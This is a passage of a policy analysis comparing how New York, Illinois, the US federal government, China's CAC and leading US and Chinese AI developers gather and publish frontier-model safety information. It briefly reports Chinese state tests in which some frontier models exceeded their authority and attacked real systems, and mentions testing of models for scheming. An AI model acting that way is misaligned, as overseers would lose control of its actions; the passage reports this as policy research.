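New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) and Illinois's SB 315 borrow heavily from California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the New York law on 27 March 2026, according to the legal briefing *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July, according to Digital Policy Alert. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three states' definitions of catastrophic risk virtually identical.

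The laws differ more on deadlines and sharing. The table draws on SB 53; the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), which contains the RAISE Act's reporting rules; and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who receives the filings** | OES | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management and homeland security agency; incident reports also go to the attorney general |
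| **Ordinary deadline for incidents** | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| **Who else may receive incident reports** | Legislature, Governor, federal government, appropriate state agencies | "Other governmental entities" | General Assembly, Governor, federal government, appropriate state agencies |
| **Who else may receive internal-use summaries** | Nobody named | "Other governmental entities" | Nobody named |
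| **First annual report** | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |

The shorter deadlines will probably matter most to the federal government. A developer that operates in all three states will have to report to New York and Illinois within three days, so federal officials could hear from either state well before California's deadline.

New York's officials have the most freedom to share. They have discretion to send both incident reports and internal-use summaries to other governmental entities, taking account of factors such as the incident's severity and the need to coordinate. They may also consider the risks to trade secrets and national security but, unlike officials in California and Illinois, are not required to.

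Section 1422 does not limit "governmental entities" to American ones, so a foreign regulator investigating an incident in its own country could plausibly argue that it qualifies. But the drafters probably had domestic bodies in mind, because the surrounding text exempts any report the office passes on from New York's freedom of information law, which does not apply to foreign ministries anyway. The office would also have a political reason to be cautious. The US Constitution leaves foreign relations largely to the federal government, and a state that sent American companies' safety files abroad without consulting the federal government would risk a dispute.

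Illinois follows California on sharing. It restricts internal-use summaries to officials with a specific need to know and names no other recipients. Its main innovation is to require large developers, starting in 2028, to commission an annual independent audit. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's framework and disclosure rules, and may read the unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read sensitive material at the developer's premises and take no notes.

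The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit and a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the audit. The auditor must describe any material departures from the rules and explain how it conducted the audit. The redacted audit may be the most valuable document for foreign governments that any of the three laws requires to be published, because someone other than the developer writes it. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee must not depend on the result.

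Illinois officials may not see much more than the public. The developer sends them the redacted audit, and even when they ask for access, the developer may make the same kinds of redaction. But if officials do hold an unredacted copy, the Act protects it from freedom of information requests, which suggests that the drafters expected them to obtain one occasionally.

Both states will also publish a list of the large developers that have filed basic disclosure statements, as Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026) shows for New York. In Illinois, the statement must name everyone who owns at least 5% of a privately held developer or did so in the previous five years. Governments that worry about foreign investment in AI might want this information. The Act does not list disclosure statements among the records exempt from freedom of information requests, so the ownership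 details may be available on request unless a general exemption for business information applies.

New York and Illinois would also lose less than California if Congress created a federal reporting system. New York would still require developers to send it copies of their federal incident reports. Illinois would accept a federal substitute only if it included comparable independent audits.

### Voluntary testing by the federal government

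The federal government learns about frontier models mainly by testing them with the developers' consent. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has agreements with major developers that let it examine models before release. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the tests focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026).

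CAISI is an AI safety institute, not a regulator. Its staff use the model themselves and can learn things that no state filing contains, but a developer can decline to take part.

The public used to see some of the center's results. In June, Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the White House had restricted the center, which had previously shared information about models' capabilities. By August, Congress was asking why the center had stopped releasing its reports. The center was still not publishing in November, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). It also had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and no permanent leader. Two former officials said the government had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office.

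CAISI's reports gave foreign governments, even those with no quarrel with the United States, a second opinion on a developer's system card from a body with early access to the model. Without those reports, they have to rely on the developer, independent testers or their own institutes. CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, so some allies may be able to do without its reports.

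### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the National Security Agency (NSA) a central role in testing. The order requires federal agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

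Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners". They work with the government to choose those partners, which receive early access so they can help secure critical infrastructure such as banks and hospitals. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence for new models.

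The order requires suitable confidentiality and nondisclosure terms for the government's access but does not specify whether those terms may allow sharing with allies. The government may share its assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not require it to publish any or to announce which models it has designated.

The detailed framework is also secret. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported on 4 August that only participating companies would see it, which left allies outside the process guessing how it worked. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

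There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. A published cyber benchmark could help a developer train its model to do well on the test, and could show an adversary which abilities American officials fear most. The case for hiding the testing procedure is weaker, because a foreign government could learn how long testing takes, who may attend and how disputes are resolved without learning how to attack anything.

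The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises the related objection that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the government can catch its mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors, and that the government publish criteria for trusted partners. Assessment by these centres would do little to reassure China, since they already work for the US Defense Department. Published criteria would be more useful abroad, because allies could at least find out whether their own institutes were eligible.

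According to The Washington Times (2026), the industry also feared that a longer testing period in an earlier draft could prevent companies from sharing models with allied countries that run their own safety tests. The final 30-day limit eases this problem. A developer may still let a foreign institute test its model, subject to US export restrictions such as those of June 2026.

The order creates a clearinghouse in which agencies, AI companies and infrastructure operators find software flaws and coordinate repairs. Some of the results should be visible to everyone. If the software is used worldwide, foreign governments will need the same patches. They could learn from a patch that a flaw existed, but usually not whether an AI model found it or which one.

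In September the President also asked leading companies to undertake "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. As of the Associated Press's November report, the administration had not said how it would monitor them.

### The bills before Congress

Members of Congress have proposed replacing some of this voluntary system with law. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the newsletter Transformer in December 2026, describes three major proposals, none of which has passed: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and allow the government to block dangerous ones.

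The proposals would give the regulator different kinds of information. Under the MONITOR Act, developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, so they would presumably have to give the regulator enough evidence to obtain it. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could learn things a company might leave out of a written report. Trahan's bill would set no binding federal safety standards.

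Any of the three could also make official exchange with Europe easier, because the EU would have a federal regulator of frontier AI to negotiate a confidentiality arrangement with. None would override stronger state laws, so developers might have to file with the new regulator as well as with California, New York and Illinois.

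## What does China's Cyberspace Administration receive, and what does it publish?

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) receives detailed files on influential algorithms and public generative AI services. It publishes a short description of each algorithm and little more than the name of each service. The official tests mainly concern what a model may say. Chinese authorities publish the rules, the tests and the lists of successful filings in Chinese, so some of what puzzles foreign readers is already public.

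### Two systems with similar names

The algorithm registry began with the CAC's rules on recommendation algorithms, which took effect in March 2022. Generative AI services file under the Interim Measures of August 2023, published in Chinese as *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023) by 国家网信办, the CAC's short Chinese name. Both systems use the term *bei'an* (备案), which translators translate as "filing" or "registration".

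Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires influential generative AI services both to undergo a security assessment and to file their algorithms, as two lawyers at the firm Han Kun, 解 and 赵 (2023), explain in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*. Such algorithms had already been brought into the registry in January 2023 by rules on "deep synthesis", meaning software that generates text, images, sound or video. Those rules cover companies that supply the technology as well as those that run the service.

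An entry in a policy database shows how easily the two systems are confused. On 1 September 2023, the CAC published its second list of deep synthesis algorithms. Digital Policy Alert's *Published Second CAC Domestic Deep Synthesis Service Algorithm Filing List* recorded the list as including authorisation to offer chatbots to the public, but a listing shows only that a company has registered an algorithm.

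| | Algorithm registry | Generative AI filing |
|---|---|---|
| **Who files** | Providers of algorithms that can influence public opinion or mobilise people | Providers of generative AI services to the public in China with the same kind of influence |
| **When** | Within 10 working days of launch | Before launch |
| **What they submit** | Training datasets and their sources, use of personal information, security self-assessment | Security assessment, test questions, blocked keywords, test accounts |
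| **What officials check** | Mainly the paperwork | The paperwork and the model's answers |
| **What the public sees** | A page of short answers | An entry on a list |

### What the algorithm registry contains

*中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), another Han Kun briefing, says the 2022 rules cover algorithms that generate content, personalise recommendations, rank items, filter search results or make dispatch decisions. The company fills in an online form and uploads its self-assessment. If the file is complete, officials have 30 working days to issue a number and publish the entry.

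The best account of the form comes from its user manual, which anyone could download. Sheehan and Du (2022) studied the manual's screenshots in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, written for the Carnegie Endowment. They found that companies must name every open-source and self-built dataset used in training, give its source, and state whether the algorithm uses biometric or other personal information. Companies also upload a security self-assessment as a PDF, which the public cannot see. Other sections of the form cover the algorithm's strategy and risks, but the manual did not show those pages.

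Public entries have six short fields, including "Algorithm Fundamentals" and "Algorithm Operating Mechanism". The entry for the "hot search" list on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, describes a calculation that amounts to this:

(search popularity + discussion popularity + dissemination popularity) × interaction rate coefficient

The description gives no value for the coefficient and no method for measuring the three kinds of popularity. Sheehan and Du thought someone who knew nothing about this particular algorithm could essentially have guessed the description.

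They also found no sign that registration gave officials direct access to the algorithm or its code. The CAC may have struggled to understand what it did receive. Sheehan and Du cite a report that staff from ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms to officials. That was in the registry's first year, and the CAC has had time to hire better specialists since. Still, a foreign government that obtained a file from 2022 might not learn much about how the algorithm worked.

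### How a generative AI service gets onto the list

Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A laboratory can therefore train a very capable model and use it internally, or sell it only abroad, without filing anything like California's internal-use summaries.

If the service is covered, the company assesses it and applies through its provincial cyberspace office. Officials then try the model themselves, in the rounds of testing and adjustment that Bit Wise described. Under Article 19, inspectors may also require the company to explain the sources, scale and types of its training data, its labelling rules and how its algorithm works. Companies have to provide this information only when inspectors ask for it, so the CAC may not have it for every service.

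A successful service joins the public list, which gives the province, the model's name, the company, a filing number and a date. China Daily noted that DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot were both on it. The list doesn't include test scores or the number of attempts the company needed.

Applications that only call a model already on the list have an easier process and register with a local office. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the national filing and 955 applications had registered locally, according to the CAC's notice of 20 November, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The national list grew by 497 in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 446 in all of 2025 by MLex's count. The number of registered applications more than doubled.

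Applications must also display the name of the model they use and its filing or registration number. A researcher could compile these notices into a list of which Chinese products depend on which models. If a serious flaw appeared in one model, the list would help a foreign government estimate how many services the flaw affected.

Scholars disagree about whether filing amounts to licensing. Bit Wise quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, who reported that many companies only had to register their security assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan wrote that regulators had in practice begun to treat registration more like a licence. Each description roughly fits one of the two current routes. An application built on someone else's approved model needs little more than registration, while a company with its own model has to satisfy officials before launch. Only the second route gives a foreign government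 much evidence that anyone has tested the model.

Foreign companies file too. In November 2026, Apple completed a filing that extended Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, to tablets and laptops in China, according to a headline that the business outlet 第一财经 (2026) ran beside its report *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案*. The CAC therefore probably holds some information about an American company's product. The US government could ask Apple for the same information without asking the Chinese government.

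### The national standard

The standard for the filing system is public, including its pass marks. GB/T 45654-2025, or 国家市场监督管理总局's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. According to its introduction, it supports filing, testing and evaluation. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei were among the organisations that helped draft it.

Companies build their own question banks. The main bank needs at least 2,000 questions, covering every language and type of content the service handles, and the company must update it monthly. Two smaller banks of at least 500 questions each test whether the model refuses what it should and answers what it should. The company also keeps a list of at least 10,000 keywords and updates it weekly. The assessors then take samples:

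| What they test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of each type | 98% acceptable |
| Model's answers, checked by people | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Model's answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
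| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The last test makes it harder for a company to pass by blocking every sensitive subject. The model must answer nearly all of the test's questions, which cover topics including China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes.

An answer is acceptable if it contains none of 31 listed risks. Eight concern breaches of "core socialist values", such as inciting subversion, damaging the country's image, promoting terrorism and spreading false information. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial misconduct, and seven concern the rights of individuals. The other two cover inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive settings such as medicine and critical infrastructure.

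The 90% pass mark applies to all these risks together, so a model can pass despite failing completely on one of them. Suppose a question bank has 2,000 questions, including the minimum of 50 on terrorism. A random sample of 1,000 would include about 25 of those. A model that gave unacceptable answers to only those 25 would score 97.5% and pass. Even if the CAC published each service's score, a foreign government would still need the results for each risk to detect such a failure.

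It is also unclear how strictly companies follow the standard. The "T" in its number marks it as recommended, and the detailed test methods are in an appendix labelled as reference material. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a translation in May 2026 (State Administration for Market Regulation, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025). In its introduction, CSET questions whether the stricter measures are enforceable, given fierce competition and how quickly Chinese companies release new models. A place on the CAC's list is therefore some evidence that a service met the pass marks, but I would not treat it as proof.

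### Weapons and loss of control

None of the 31 risks is about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or a model escaping human control. A request for bomb-making instructions might still count as promoting terrorism or violence, or fall under the catch-all for content that other laws prohibit. But a fixed set of questions cannot show how much help a determined expert could get from a model over several days, or what the model does when it can run software and use the internet.

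A self-assessment could go further than the standard requires. Sheehan and Du thought the algorithm registry's self-assessment might cover misuse of generative models, but they could not see any of these assessments.

In September 2026, the standards committee TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) in Chinese and English, under the CAC's guidance. The framework makes preventing loss of control one of its five governing principles and warns that AI is showing signs of accelerating its own improvement. Its appendices cover how to grade risks and how to manage AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The framework is advisory and does not oblige developers to file anything.

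Hu Naying, a safety official at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, discussed the academy's tests in 新华网's *AI越界警示* (2026). The academy had found that some frontier models exceeded their authority and attacked real systems under particular test conditions. Hu wrote that China still needed to improve its methods for assessing dangerous autonomous abilities and risks during development, and that the most autonomous models needed stronger independent testing before release. Because Hu did not name the models, a foreign government can learn from the article that a Chinese state body runs such tests, but not which developers' models behaved this way.

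The new binding rules of 2026 mostly deal with other subjects. Measures on AI services that imitate human interaction took effect in July, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm 植德律师事务所. The Supreme People's Court has also issued an opinion on liability. *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026) explains that harm alone does not make the provider of a software-based generative AI service liable, but that greater autonomy raises the standard of care. This gives companies a reason to keep good test records, but not to send them to the CAC.

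A broader law may follow. On 3 November, an official at China's planning agency said the government was speeding up AI legislation and that developers should disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, according to 凤凰网's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026). The official did not say whether companies would disclose these to the public or only to regulators, which matters to foreign governments.

### Incident reports

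China's general cybersecurity rules require much faster incident reporting than the European and Californian rules on AI. Under CAC measures in force since 1 November 2025, an ordinary network operator must report a sufficiently serious incident to its provincial cyberspace office within four hours. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour. Operators must also submit a full account of the causes and the response within 30 days after the incident ends.

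The measures define an incident's seriousness largely by damage to networks and data. For example, operators must report a leak of personal information about more than a million people, or an incident that causes direct losses of more than 5 million yuan. Under the measures, an AI company would have to report a destructive attack, but probably not a model that deceived testers without disrupting a network or exposing data.

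The CAC does not routinely publish the reports. A foreign government would usually hear about an incident from the company, the press or victims in its own country.

Other countries have this gap too. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report written mainly by Chinese researchers, assessed public information about 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. It also found weaknesses in exchanging information about risks across borders.

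### What is secret and what is only in Chinese

Foreign governments can read more of the Chinese record than English-language accounts suggest, but some of it is inconvenient to find. In November 2026, for example, Guangdong announced that it had 266 filed services. 第一财经 (2026), in *广东省新增36款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务*, reproduced the province's latest additions as an image, which an ordinary text search would miss.

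| Material | Who can read it |
|---|---|
| Laws, CAC notices, national and provincial lists | Anyone, mostly in Chinese |
| The national standard | Anyone, in Chinese or CSET's English translation |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Anyone, in Chinese or English |
| Self-assessments, dataset names, question banks and keyword lists | The company and the authorities |
| Test results, failed filings and the reasons for failure | The company and the authorities |
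| Incident reports | The company and the authorities |

A good translator could therefore explain what Chinese officials test and how they score it, but not how a particular model performed, unless its developer chose to publish the results.

### Can the filings leave China?

Chinese law has no clear equivalent of the EU AI Act's Article 78. Article 19 of the Interim Measures requires officials and assessors to protect state secrets, trade secrets and personal information, and bars them from leaking this material or "illegally" providing it to others. That wording could allow a transfer that another law permits, but the Measures do not describe one.

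State secrecy law is a further barrier. The authorities can classify information whose disclosure would harm national security or interests, and a 2024 revision also covers "work secrets", sensitive official information that does not qualify as a state secret. The CAC's assessment of a model could fall into either category. A foreign government could not easily check whether it did, and an official who shared the assessment in the mistaken belief that it was not secret could face serious punishment.

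Rules on data exports mainly restrict companies. A company that wants to send "important data" abroad must first pass a CAC security assessment. China has also restricted exports of some personalised recommendation technology since 2020, and those restrictions could cover technical details in an algorithm filing. These rules would probably not stop China's leaders from sharing a file with another government if they wanted to, but getting their political approval would be harder than completing the paperwork.

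Under a separate rule in force since September 2021, companies and researchers in China may not share information about undisclosed flaws in network products with foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker. If a Chinese laboratory's model found a dangerous flaw in an American company's software, the laboratory could warn the company but not the US government, though the company could then pass on the warning.

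The Data Security Law creates a more direct conflict with Europe. Article 36 forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. If the AI Office demanded test records from DeepSeek, the company might have to ask Beijing for permission to reply. The AI Office may not count as a law enforcement body, but the Chinese term can include regulators that impose fines. If it does count, DeepSeek could face a European penalty for withholding the records or a Chinese one for sending them without approval.

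## What do US and Chinese developers publish, and how do the two records compare?

The leading American developers publish a safety framework and a report on the risks of each major model. Most Chinese developers publish neither, or publish very little about severe risks. But they often release their models' weights, so a foreign government can run tests on these models that it cannot run on most American ones.

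China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports on a review by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to a specific model in 31 cases, and only nine of those results were available by launch. It found no safety disclosure at all for 813 models, although the companies may have tested some of them privately.

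The 3.6% figure is less damning than it looks, because the count gives a minor or outdated model the same weight as a company's flagship. The article also has no equivalent figure for American companies. It is more worrying that only nine results were available by launch. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded its weights, so a foreign government needs the results by the day of release.

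### What the American companies publish

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published safety frameworks and expanded them as American and European legal deadlines approached, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026.

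Anthropic came first with a C+. The institute praised Anthropic's tests of whether its models can do AI research on their own and whether they scheme (pursue hidden aims). OpenAI led on risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with a wider range of outside testers. Google DeepMind had extended its framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and the internal use of models, but the institute could not tell which body inside the company could stop a release without its executives' agreement.

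Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing more detail on how it identifies threats. xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Its published evaluations had no data on whether its models could speed up AI research, and it had no procedure connecting a dangerous test result to a decision about release. A foreign government can therefore learn much more about Anthropic than about xAI, even though California's publication rules apply to both.

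The frameworks are also vague about what companies would do in a crisis. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%.

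Those scores measure written commitments, not whether companies keep them, and several companies have since revised their frameworks. The main weakness Stelling and colleagues identified was that most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as serious as pausing development. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Even a close reading of all twelve frameworks would not let a foreign ministry predict when any of the companies would pause development.

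Revisions to the frameworks are easier to interpret. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. A rival government can see these changes by comparing the published versions. They are not reassuring, but they are probably among the most useful facts in the American record.

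The companies publish less about incidents. OpenAI regularly reports on malicious uses of its models that it has disrupted, and Anthropic and Google publish similar accounts. These reports help foreign governments recognise new methods of attack, but they mostly describe what criminals and foreign agents did, and they show the company catching them. A company has much less reason to voluntarily report losing control of its own model.

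### What the Chinese companies publish

In June 2026, none of the three Chinese companies in the Future of Life Institute's index had published a safety framework. DeepSeek became the first of them to do so on 3 December, when it posted a 12-page summary of its risk management policy. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the company will now approve the release of a model's weights separately from its launch as an online service. It compares each new model with the strongest downloadable model and with the leading closed models, then assigns it a tier in each of the four areas:

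| Tier | Capability in the area | Conditions for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| **L1** | Below the strongest downloadable model | Ordinary safety assessment |
| **L2** | At least equal to the strongest downloadable model, but below the leading closed models | Analysis of "red lines", measures to reduce the risk, approval by an ethics committee |
| **L3** | At least equal to the leading closed models | Documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin below the red lines, approval by the committee |

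Before releasing any model's weights, DeepSeek will test the model without the filters that protect its online service. This is sensible because anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without those filters. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, adds that the company distinguishes between a model that can deceive people and one that is inclined to do so.

The tiers depend on what other companies have released. A reasonable argument for this is that a weaker model gives attackers little extra help if they can already download a stronger one. But the thresholds rise as competitors advance, so a model that counts as L3 for cyberattacks this year might count as L2 next year without becoming any less dangerous. Stelling and colleagues found the same practice in several of the frameworks they scored, and warned that it could let a whole industry lower its standards together.

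The red lines should limit this drift, since they do not depend on competitors. DeepSeek refers to the red-line categories in the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, which the Beijing organisation Concordia AI published with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, so outsiders can look up what the categories cover. They will find it harder to check how DeepSeek applies them, because the company relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numbers. ChinaTechNews also notes that DeepSeek has not promised to publish its full analysis of the safety margin for the most capable models.

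With each future model, foreign governments will get a statement listing the risks DeepSeek evaluated and its reasons for publishing. The statement might not include test results. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) reports that the committee that approves releases will draw its members from the company's own management, legal, product and other teams, with outside experts invited when necessary. Such a committee is a weaker check than an independent audit.

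DeepSeek may have been testing for severe risks well before it published a policy. In 2025, DIGITIMES relayed a South China Morning Post report, based on unnamed sources, that the company had quietly completed an evaluation of frontier risks. The evaluation's scope and timing were not public. If the report was accurate, DeepSeek knew more about these risks than it had published.

Alibaba and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) each received a D- from the Future of Life Institute. The institute credited Alibaba with disclosing more than its Chinese peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. It considered Z.ai more open in general, and found that it had some measures for responding to incidents and limiting risks from internal use. Z.ai was the only Chinese company to answer the institute's survey. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Alibaba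 and DeepSeek did not respond, but neither did xAI or France's Mistral.

Much less is known about Moonshot, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, MiniMax and StepFun, which the institute did not grade. In October 2026, the newsletter AI Safety in China reported that ByteDance had a new safety department and that Moonshot's Kimi models had limits on offensive cyber use. These signs are encouraging, but they are not enough for a foreign government to tell how dangerous either company's models are.

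### Commitments and tests organised by Chinese industry and the state

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed voluntary safety commitments drawn up by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a state-backed trade body. They agreed to test their models for weaknesses and to be more open about what the models can do. The commitments resemble those that Western companies made at the Seoul AI summit earlier that year. The main difference is that the Seoul commitments led twelve companies to publish frameworks.

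China's closest equivalent to a foreign AI safety institute is a network of research bodies called the China AI Safety and Development Association. The Carnegie Endowment traces the association to the concerns of a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s, and describes safety as a potential policy priority that came second to economic growth. TC260's advisory framework of September 2026 does not require companies to publish anything.

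State-linked researchers test Chinese models. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) released evaluations of 15 models from three companies in July 2025. Some of its tests have found high risks, but CAICT has mostly published the results without naming the models. This protects the participating companies and may be why they agree to take part.

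By July 2026, Chinese authorities had started building a benchmark to evaluate the safety of AI models, which could give outsiders more information, according to Chen (2026), *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*. The concerns Chen mentions are data leaks and hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Scores on those subjects would be useful to customers, but a foreign defence ministry would learn little from them about weapons or cyberattacks.

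The table below sets out the position of each company in late 2026. Where the evidence is older, it gives the date.

| Company | Safety framework | Reports on major models | Dangerous-capability results | Incident disclosure | Outside testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | Yes | Yes | Detailed | Misuse reports | Before release |
| **OpenAI** | Yes | Yes | Detailed | Regular misuse reports | Before release, several testers |
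| **Google DeepMind** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Misuse reports | Before release |
| **Meta** | Yes | Yes | Some | No regular series | Rewards for reported flaws |
| **xAI** | Yes | Yes | Some, with none on AI research | No regular series | Agreement with CAISI |
| **DeepSeek** | Summary, December 2026 | Technical reports; risk statements promised | Rarely published | No regular series | After release, by CAISI, CAICT and Concordia AI |
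| **Alibaba** | None by June 2026 | Technical reports | Rarely published | No regular series | After release, by CAICT |
| **Z.ai** | None by June 2026 | Technical reports | Rarely published | No regular series | After release, by CAISI and CAICT |
| **Moonshot, ByteDance and others** | None by December 2025 | Seldom with safety results | Rarely published | No regular series | Little public information |

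### What the comparative studies measure

The studies disagree about how far behind the Chinese companies are, mainly because they measure different things.

| Study | What it assesses | Chinese companies included | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stelling and colleagues** | 12 published frameworks, 65 criteria | None | Scores from 8% to 34% |
| **Future of Life Institute** | 9 companies, 37 indicators | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai | Chinese companies D- or F; American companies from C+ to F |
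| **Foundation Model Transparency Index** | Disclosures by 13 companies | Alibaba, DeepSeek | Both in the bottom half |
| **SemiAnalysis** | Safety results for 857 models | Nine | Results for 3.6% of models |
| **World Internet Conference** | Readiness of 24 countries, 22 indicators | None assessed | No ranking |

Stelling and colleagues could score only companies that had published a framework, and no Chinese company had. Their study is good evidence about the quality of Western frameworks, but it cannot show whether Chinese companies manage risks better or worse in private.

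The Future of Life Institute's index favours Western forms of publication in places. Five of its ten indicators on information sharing concern voluntary initiatives: the EU's Code of Practice, a reporting scheme run by the G7 group of rich democracies, the Seoul commitments, a public statement on superintelligence, and the institute's own survey. China belongs to neither the EU nor the G7. Signing the Chinese industry's commitments earns no credit on any of the ten indicators.

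This bias cannot explain the whole gap. The risk assessment indicators cover whether a company tests for dangerous capabilities, how hard it tries to draw them out, and whether outsiders check the results. These criteria are as relevant to Chinese companies as to American ones. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai all received an F for risk assessment, while the five American companies ranged from D- to C+. However, the grades depend heavily on public evidence, so a company that tested thoroughly but published nothing would still score badly.

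The institute also made some allowance for Chinese law. It gave Alibaba and Z.ai a D- for their safety frameworks although neither had published one, explaining that the ratings largely reflected the regulatory environment. It gave DeepSeek an F with the same explanation. The three companies work under the same national rules, so the difference is hard to justify on regulatory grounds alone.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, places less weight on severe risks. It covers matters such as how companies acquire training data, how people use the models, and how companies monitor them. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40, partly because the researchers raised the standard. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18 (Stanford University, 2025).

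A blog post, *Do know about the AI transparency index?*, gives DeepSeek a score of 32 and Alibaba 26. If those figures are right, DeepSeek scored slightly higher than Meta, and both Chinese companies scored higher than Mistral. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) shows that the researchers had to compile the reports on Alibaba and DeepSeek themselves, as they did for the US companies Anthropic and xAI.

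Nationality is therefore a poor predictor of general transparency. A government worried about biological weapons should not be much reassured by this, because a company can score well without publishing any tests for that danger. IBM, which had the highest score at 95, makes models that are far from the most capable.

The World Internet Conference survey of November 2026 assesses countries rather than companies, and it warns against treating the results as a ranking. It also suggests what Chinese and Western specialists can agree on, since its contributors included staff from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax, as well as Murray and another of the researchers who scored the twelve frameworks. The survey found that most countries had suitable institutions but were weaker at technical testing and verifying compliance. It called for safety evaluations that outsiders can compare and review,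 which few Chinese companies currently publish.

### Why Chinese companies publish less

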